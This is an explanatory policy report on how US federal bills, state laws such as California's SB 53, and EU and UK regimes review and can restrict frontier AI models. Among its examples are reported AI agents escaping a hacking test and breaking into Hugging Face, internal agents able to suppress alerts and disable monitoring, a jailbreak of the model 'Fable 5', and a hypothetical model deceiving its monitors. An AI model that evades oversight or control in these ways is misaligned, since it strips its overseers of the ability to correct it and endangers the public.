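No law requires the White House to tell Congress when it asks a company to hold back a model, so members have had to ask. In August, senators asked for an explanation of the review policy, but the framework had still not been published by December.

A letter from members has no legal force. A committee can subpoena documents or witnesses, and if someone refuses to comply, the House or Senate can vote to hold them in contempt. But the majority party controls subpoenas, and in 2026 Republicans, the president's party, led the committees in both chambers. Enforcing a subpoena against the executive branch is also slow, because the Justice Department rarely prosecutes officials of its own administration and a lawsuit can outlast the Congress that started it.

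If a committee insisted on seeing the framework, the government would have weaker grounds for refusing than it had against Protect Democracy. The Freedom of Information Act does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. The president could still claim executive privilege, which protects advice and internal discussion, but that would be harder to justify for a finished procedure that officials have already explained to several companies. The committee could read the classified parts in a closed session.

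Congress can also get information through export control law. Commerce must give a committee with jurisdiction the information it obtains from companies under the Export Control Reform Act if either the committee's chair or its senior minority member asks. The minority party could therefore request much of what Anthropic told Commerce about the Fable 5 jailbreak without a subpoena.

In Congress, the launches have so far mainly changed what members are willing to support. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would back an AI bill that overrode state laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. He finally persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the announcement of Mythos had motivated her.

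### Compulsory tests or private verifiers?

The oldest of these proposals, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, is among the strictest on testing. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in the autumn of 2025. According to an opinion article in Fortune (2026), developers would have to submit their most advanced models for testing and risk assessment before deployment. The Department of Energy would run the programme, and a developer that deployed a covered model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. But the bill set no score that a model must reach, so a poor result would not itself break the law.

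The Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in early June 2026, would rely on private inspectors instead. Large developers would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, obtain an outside audit and refrain from punishing whistleblowers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). ArcaMax reports that verifiers licensed through CAISI would check each large developer twice a year, and that violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

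*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that on July 23 the two sponsors introduced the part about frontier models separately, as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill is now before the U.S. House of Representatives. It was revised in November, but the provisions described here are from the July text.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as Biden's 2023 order. Its definitions include open-weight models, which the White House framework leaves out. A developer's duties depend on its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

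- Every frontier developer has to publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks no later than its launch, and report serious safety incidents to Commerce.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, also has to publish a safety framework, follow it, and commission an independent audit every year.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, also has to retain a licensed verifier, which can see its unredacted records at any time.

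The verifier assesses a company's overall risk management, including whether its precautions make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could be lenient for a very useful model. Suppose a model brings $1 billion in benefits a year and has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so the model would pass on a simple calculation, though many people would not accept the risk.

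The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no compulsory government test before a launch, so a company could presumably comply with the FRONTIER Act without letting CAISI or the NSA use its model first. In that respect the act requires less than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and less than the leading companies already do voluntarily at the White House's request.

King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks the reliance on verifiers is a strength, because Congress would not have to write technical standards that soon go out of date. But few organisations can do this work yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) expects that developing the testing methods and a supply of certified assessors will take years. The FRONTIER Act gives Commerce 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers.

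The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. Few firms might take the job otherwise, but the protection leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for careless work. How well that penalty deters carelessness depends largely on whether Commerce is willing to revoke licences.

### How would an emergency order work?

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could apply to a model's development or internal use as well as its release, so officials could act at stages that the current review mostly doesn't cover.

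The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model has to contribute in one of three ways:

- It gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
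- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

"Imminent" means only that the risk is "present or impending". An official and a company could easily disagree about whether a risk is impending if several more steps are needed before it causes harm.

The procedure has several stages:

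1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the secretary has to explain why in writing.
2. The secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect at once and lasts at most 45 days.
3. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, must share the information behind the order, and has to show that adequate evidence supports it.
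4. To keep the restriction in place, the secretary has to make a full written finding and issue a final order. This lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding.
5. The company can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary must send Congress a copy of every order and the basis for it within three days.

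A company that defied an order could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. Most other violations would cost up to $1 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day for a full year would take about a fifth of the revenue of a company that only just counts as very large, but would be a minor expense for a much bigger one.

The procedure is weakest at the beginning. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, and an officer chosen by the secretary could run the hearing. A company kept from offering its newest model for six weeks might lose its lead over competitors even if it eventually got a fair hearing.

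In return, the companies would get protection against other federal powers. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and companies could sue over actions that bypassed it. The wording covers actions with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which might include heavy informal pressure. But officials could still use another power if they gave a different reason. The Fable letter cited military-intelligence uses, so a similar letter might still be allowed.

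### Would the act reach the incidents of 2026?

The damage threshold is high. None of the incidents that AI companies disclosed over the summer, including the break-in at Hugging Face, appears to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Politico's reporting as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Officials could argue that such an incident revealed a much larger danger, but they would have to show that the danger was impending.

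After that break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containment, which means keeping a model inside the systems where its developer is running it (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A rule requiring containment would probably do more to prevent another break-in like the Hugging Face one than an emergency power with a billion-dollar threshold, because developers would have to take precautions before anyone had proved a catastrophic risk.

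Another House bill, from June 25, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

### The Senate draft and the proposed ban

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, have been negotiating their own bill with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Their September draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) attributes these terms to Reuters' sources. No text was public at the time, and the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should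 have.

A duty of care is broader than a power to block because it would apply throughout a model's development and wouldn't depend on an official spotting an emergency. It is also vague, so companies might not know what it required until a regulator or court had decided some cases.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Developers who ignored the rules could face 20 years in prison, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports. Reason objects that the bill would make existing AI illegal.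 Disputes under the bill would mainly be about whether a system had the forbidden traits, and adding better safeguards to a system that had them would not exempt it from the ban.

### What does Anthropic want?

Anthropic has made three sets of proposals since June, and they are not easy to reconcile.

In June, days before the Fable order, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airplanes. It said that they should have to undergo technical testing, and that their release should be "blocked or reversed" if they fell short of high safety standards. Anthropic's accompanying framework, which has the same title, would let the government block or deter models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". The framework names four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research and so increases the other three. Fines would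 depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to lawmakers. It would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge for an order to block a model, and no other department or official could suspend one.

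On November 30, Amodei published another letter to policymakers. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, counts five areas of regulation in it, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Terry says the ideas have met a "chilly reception" outside the company.

These positions may appear to conflict because the June framework would let the government act on a significant risk, while the October draft requires an imminent one and a judge's agreement. The reported grounds for a block also no longer include automated research. The November letter asks for a delay that would not require proof of danger. By October, Anthropic also had an obvious reason to want a judge involved, because Commerce had shut down the company's two newest models since June.

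Anthropic denies that it has changed its position. A spokesperson told Politico that the October bill represents the proposals the company has advocated since June. The June documents offer some support for this, as they suggest that lawmakers could begin with a lighter approach and adapt it as models advance. Amodei also wrote in June that much more aggressive measures might become necessary, perhaps relatively soon, but that policy should not get ahead of the dangers.

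That answer works for the waiting period. A country can have a general speed limit and still require strong evidence before taking away a particular driver's licence. The answer is less convincing on the standard for a block, because "significant" and "imminent" would lead to different decisions about the same model.

The four proposals with the most developed blocking powers compare as follows.

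| | FRONTIER Act, July | Senate draft, September | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Those with the most advanced capabilities | Trained with over 10²⁵ operations, by developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Frontier models |
| Who tests or assesses | Licensed private verifiers | In dispute | Independent evaluators | Private evaluators registered with Commerce |
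| Ground for a block | Imminent catastrophic risk | Government judges the model unsafe | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | Imminent risk above $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Who decides | Commerce secretary, with later court review | The government, with a challenge in federal court | The government, with protection against misuse of the power | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
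| State law | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides state AI laws | No override unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Overrides some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incidents |

Under the October draft, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Bot Mutiny quotes TechCrunch questioning how this would keep money from influencing an evaluation. An evaluator that expects to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if the contract doesn't tie payment to the results.

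### Fable 5 under three standards

How would these rules have worked on June 12? The evidence against Fable 5 was the Amazon researchers' jailbreak, which by Anthropic's later account unlocked no capabilities that weaker models lacked. But the underlying model was extremely good at hacking, so it was reasonable to worry about what a better jailbreak might unlock.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have had trouble justifying a final order, because it would have needed to explain in writing how this bypass created an impending risk of a billion-dollar attack. Anthropic would have replied that other models already provided the help, but the bill is unclear about whether that counts. The definition covers only weapons help that is "not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. However, a separate exclusion for public information applies only if people can get it from a source other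 than a general-purpose AI model.

A provisional order would have been much easier to issue, since it needs only a preliminary determination. An order served on June 12 could have lasted until July 27. If Anthropic had requested a hearing that day, it would have had a decision by July 12, and the restriction would have ended by July 19 unless Commerce issued a final order. The act could therefore have permitted a shutdown as long as the real one, which lasted 18 days, with no court reviewing the evidence. But Anthropic would have received reasons and normally a chance to fix the problem first, and Commerce could have limited the order to particular users or uses.

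Anthropic's October draft would almost certainly have kept Fable 5 online. Commerce would have had to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, using evidence of a few flaws that other models could also find. The draft also relies on findings from registered evaluators, and the outsiders who tested Fable 5 before launch had reported no universal jailbreak.

The framework Anthropic published in June would have given officials a better case against the company's own model than the standard it proposed after the shutdown, because they would not have had to show that the harm was close. They could have argued that a model this capable, with safeguards that had failed once within days, posed a significant risk. The favourable test results might still have defeated that argument.

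### The bargain over state law

The main bargaining chip for supporters of federal legislation is preemption, meaning federal law overriding state law on the same subject. Companies want one set of rules, and the White House has said it does too. In March 2026 it asked Congress to turn its AI principles into law, and David Sacks complained of "50 different state regulatory regimes", the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. Many Democrats won't give up state protections without strong federal ones. In November 2025, a letter released by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) opposed using the annual defence bill to stop states from enforcing their AI laws.

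The Great American AI Act offered a compromise by limiting preemption of state laws to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The FRONTIER Act has no such time limit, but it lists the subjects states could no longer regulate: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the sponsors are targeting frontier safety laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive safety reports and sue for the fines,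 but states could not make the federal rules stricter.

The bill's wording leaves some doubt about whether it would block existing state laws. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers, but it sets no baseline for "new". A state could argue that its statute already existed and so imposes nothing new. Trahan's summary suggests that existing laws would be blocked too, but a court might give the text more weight.

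The Institute for Security and Technology warns of a gap if preemption takes effect before federal testing methods exist. The FRONTIER Act could create a gap because its preemption clause has no delayed start date, while large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their safety frameworks and commission their first audits. During that year, state rules might be unenforceable while the main federal rules are not yet in force. Congress could easily fix this by delaying preemption until the federal duties apply.

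### Where do the bills stand, and why has none passed?

- The AI Risk Evaluation Act has not become law more than a year after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it.
- The Great American AI Act began as a discussion draft, and its sponsors moved the frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act.
- The FRONTIER Act started with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House referred it to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It had not become law by early December.
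- The Senate negotiators were still working on their bill in October.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has not become law.
- Anthropic's draft had no publicly named sponsor when Politico reported on it in October.

Disagreement over preemption explains much of the delay. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so Republicans can't pass one without Democrats. Republicans also disagree among themselves. In Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026), Senator Cynthia Lummis, who supports some preemption, said the hard part is deciding on the level.

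But a deal on state law would not be enough, because supporters of federal action also disagree about whether private firms or public officials should lead the review of models. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to test their models. Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups also want the government to have a larger role in review than the Senate negotiators have offered. OpenAI has endorsed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

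AI bills also compete for time. Cruz cancelled a markup, a session where a committee amends and votes on a bill, before the August recess because he wanted to focus on child safety. In the House, 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and find a new majority.

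## What do US states require before a launch?

No state makes a developer get permission before launching a frontier model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report on each new model by the day of its release. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. In December 2026, California lawmakers introduced much tougher bills, including one that would let the state shut a model down in an emergency.

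### Which developers do the laws cover?

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers models, including open-weight ones, trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 executive order. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, so a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train would exceed the threshold after another 2 × 10²⁵.

Most of the duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. A start-up with a very large model but little revenue would have to produce a basic report on the model but not a safety plan.

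New York's original bill defined covered models by computing power and a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The act now uses California's definition of a covered model and, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, the same $500 million revenue threshold.

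### What does a developer owe?

SB 53 requires a large developer's safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, to explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it addresses such a risk. The plan must also cover outside testing, protecting the model's parameters from theft, and the dangers of using models inside the company. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as the FRONTIER Act, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage.

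Frontier developers must publish a report by the time they release a new model or a substantially modified version of one. The report must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The system cards that leading companies already publish can meet these requirements, so the main change for those companies is that publication is now mandatory.

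Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, confidential summaries of any risk assessments covering internal use of their models. These are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. The federal review framework has no known equivalent.

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours, according to Hochul's December 2025 announcement of the act.

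SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections apply only to people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

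In California, a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. According to Hochul's announcement, New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with billions in revenue, bad publicity would probably matter more than the fine.

### Can either state stop a launch?

Under California's SB 53, a developer could find a serious risk, publish its findings and release the model the same day. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law doesn't require a company to reduce a risk it has found, even in a model already in use.

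The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments later removed the ban. Governor Hochul complained in her signing memo of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

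SB 53 can still restrict a release indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer's framework says it won't release a model without certain safeguards, releasing one without them violates the law. This gives developers a reason to promise less. They can also weaken an existing framework, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

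In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend California's approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology changes too fast for fixed rules. They accept that it is only a first step and that the state needs better ways to check what companies report. This defence was stronger in 2025, when there was less evidence of harm.

### Heron under both laws

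Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from the federal review example, launches in 2027, and its developer used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train it and earned $2 billion in 2026. Both laws will be in force by the launch. New York's closely follows California's, so most of the dates should be the same under both.

- Before Heron: The company already has a published framework if it has trained an earlier frontier model. If Heron is its first, the duty begins when training starts.
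- April 3: Federal officials get access. No state report is due, because SB 53 doesn't count access for evaluation as a release.
- May 3: Partners start using Heron to find flaws in their own software. This probably does count as a release, so the report is due four weeks before the public launch.
- June 1: The company releases Heron to everyone. It owes another report if it has substantially modified the model since May.
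- June 10: The company discovers that Heron deceived its monitors during ordinary work, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. It has until June 13 to tell New York and June 25 to tell California.

Federal secrecy could leave the May report incomplete. SB 53 lets companies redact information to protect national security, and it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If the terms of the NSA's access to Heron barred the company from discussing the results, Californians might never read them.

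### Has any state acted against a developer?

No state is known to have penalised a company over a launch in 2026. The biggest state case concerns a test that went wrong: California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of deceiving the public about safety and of being a "public nuisance". He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations.

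OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. It said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident.

The break-in may not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53. Three of the law's four categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and none of these is known to have occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI's agents escaped during a hacking test, so lawyers could argue over whether this category applies. Bonta also cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so by deception during ordinary work, that would fit the fourth category better.

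### What is California proposing?

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety rules in September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revived the idea of a "kill switch" from a bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024. The order did not require one. Four outside experts advised on the resulting report, which Newsom's office released on November 18.

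*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists a report's main recommendations. The state would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input. According to the Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch* (2026), the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. The recommendations would also cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

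#### The December bills

Lawmakers turned much of this into bills on December 7. The ASSURE Act (AB 1) is by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, with Speaker Robert Rivas as co-author. Mowshowitz's commentary on the bills, *RTFB* (2026), describes it as a tougher SB 53 that places evaluators inside companies and lowers the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations. The act would also let state officials stop a model's training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. An evaluator inside a company could find problems months before launch, when a model is already in internal use.

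Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit how much of its computing power a company can use for AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety, and make companies wait before using a new model for that research. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving companies, which would have to submit independently verified safety reports every month. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter. Bonta formally sponsors both bills.

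State senators also introduced a package with a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to work quickly with lawmakers on incident reporting and shutdown authority. A bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028 unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it effective immediately.

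#### Objections and replies

Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. To address this, the November report proposes that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Assigning auditors would reduce this pressure more than licensing them, because a company could no longer choose the most lenient auditor.

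Another common complaint is that heavy rules protect the largest companies from competition. Mowshowitz replies that the bills' meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier developers, so they put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This reply is convincing for AB 1, but less so for SB 27 if its cap on AI research is a share of each company's computing power. Under a 10% cap, a company with a million chips could use 100,000 for AI research, while one with 200,000 could use only 20,000. An OpenAI employee known as Roon, who likes AB 1, also worries about such caps.

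Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but would not have done so a year earlier, because he would have worried that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks self-improving AI could be less than a year away and that waiting is the greater risk. The case for SB 27 therefore depends heavily on that forecast, but embedded evaluators would be useful even if progress were slower.

Anthropic has welcomed the November report's attention to independent evaluation. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, co-wrote the Carnegie report before joining the company. Several OpenAI employees have praised the December bills, but that doesn't commit OpenAI to supporting them.

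A company could also challenge the shutdown power by arguing that California has no authority over computers in other states. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-6 Astra in Texas. California would have a stronger case against a company headquartered in the state, but a court would probably have to decide.

### What have other states and Washington done?

Illinois is the only other state with a law of this kind. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and it is the first to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors check whether a company has followed its own published standards (NYU Stern, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company with weak standards could still pass. The law takes effect in January 2027, but companies don't have to publish a framework or undergo audits until January 2028.

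Federal attempts to stop state AI regulation have so far not overturned these laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's December 2025 order against state AI rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress has not passed any of the bills that would override these three. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* describes two lawsuits by xAI, which target a California law on training data and Colorado's AI Act rather than these three.

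The complaint about a patchwork of state rules is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because the three laws are similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says they amount to a de facto national standard. If California adopts the December bills, its rules will differ sharply from those of the other two states, and companies will have a stronger argument for federal preemption.

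## How do other governments review frontier models?

The European Union, Britain and China review AI models differently. EU law makes developers of the most capable models assess the dangers and report to a regulator by launch day, and the regulator can have a model withdrawn. Britain tests models before release by agreement with the companies and has no power to stop a launch. China makes companies file with the authorities before they open an AI service to the public, but the tests mostly cover the content of a model's output, and much less what it could help someone do.

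### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning dangers that come from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely enough to harm public health, safety or fundamental rights across the EU. The act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add a model to the category even if it used less computing power. This flexibility partly offsets the weakness of computing power as a measure of danger.

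Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission can know about a model months before the public does. Heron, the imaginary model from the earlier examples, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and would have crossed the European threshold a thirtieth of the way through. Its developer would have known that before training started. Under the US framework, the developer chooses whether and when to ask officials about a model.

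Article 55 of the act then requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against theft and tampering. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks to address, while the US order covers only hacking ability. The act exempts open-weight models from some paperwork unless they carry systemic risk, so a frontier developer can't avoid these duties by publishing its model's parameters.

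#### What the AI Office receives

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets much of its information through a Code of Practice that independent experts completed in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the act. The code's safety chapter tells signatories what to send:

- A safety framework explains how the company assesses and limits systemic risks. The company must have one within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and must give the Office a copy within five working days of adopting it.
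- A model report is due by the time the model goes on the European market. It covers the model's abilities, test results and safeguards, and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The Office can accept a delay of up to 15 working days if the company sends an interim report first.
- Incident reports have deadlines that depend on the harm. A company has two days after learning that its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

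The code also calls for independent evaluators to test models, unless a model is similar to one already known to be safe enough or the company has searched for qualified evaluators without success.

The code doesn't require a company to wait for the Office's answer, so a company could send its report and launch the same day, as in California. Unlike the Californian public, though, the Office gets the report without redactions and can now demand whatever is missing.

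#### Can the Office take a model off the market?

Yes, though probably not quickly. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, sets out the main powers that began on that date, which come from four articles of the act:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The developer has to provide access, which may include source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts.
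3. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer comply with the act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

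The American Fable order took two models offline within hours, but the Commission would normally have to gather evidence first. It can hold talks with the developer before requesting a measure, and the developer can challenge the result in the EU's courts. The delay would be a serious drawback if a model were already helping someone attack hospitals. In the dispute over Fable 5's jailbreak, this process would have been useful because it would have made officials explain what was wrong.

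The Commission's power to inspect a model before release is less certain. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has this power. Article 92 doesn't require a model to be on the market already, but another article exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. A developer that wanted to keep an unfinished model from the Office would probably rely on that exemption.

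#### The first months of enforcement

The Office first used its new powers on August 24, when it sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those whose models carry systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative until then. There is no public report that the Office has used its power to evaluate a model, restricted one or fined a developer.

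Enforcement of the EU's rules on AI models makes Brussels the world's top AI regulator, according to Euronews (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). That is defensible on paper, but Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit has only 36 staff. They can read developers' reports critically but are probably too few to repeat the tests for every new frontier model.

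Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively. The code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches seems to fit this case. But the break-in happened before the Office could enforce anything, and OpenAI was testing the models internally, where it is least clear that the act applies.

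Europeans lost access to frontier models in 2026 because of decisions in the United States. The Fable order shut them out of Fable 5 until July 1, and in September Anthropic at first offered its next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, only to American organisations. There is no public sign that the AI Act caused either delay.

### The United Kingdom

UK AISI has tested leading models before release and found ways around their safeguards. But no British law requires developers to submit their models, wait for the results or act on them. In September 2026, American officials showed that they could easily interrupt this arrangement.

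Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, linked the decision to wider concerns about the AI industry's transparency. Anthropic's announcement said it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners access, in the US and abroad.

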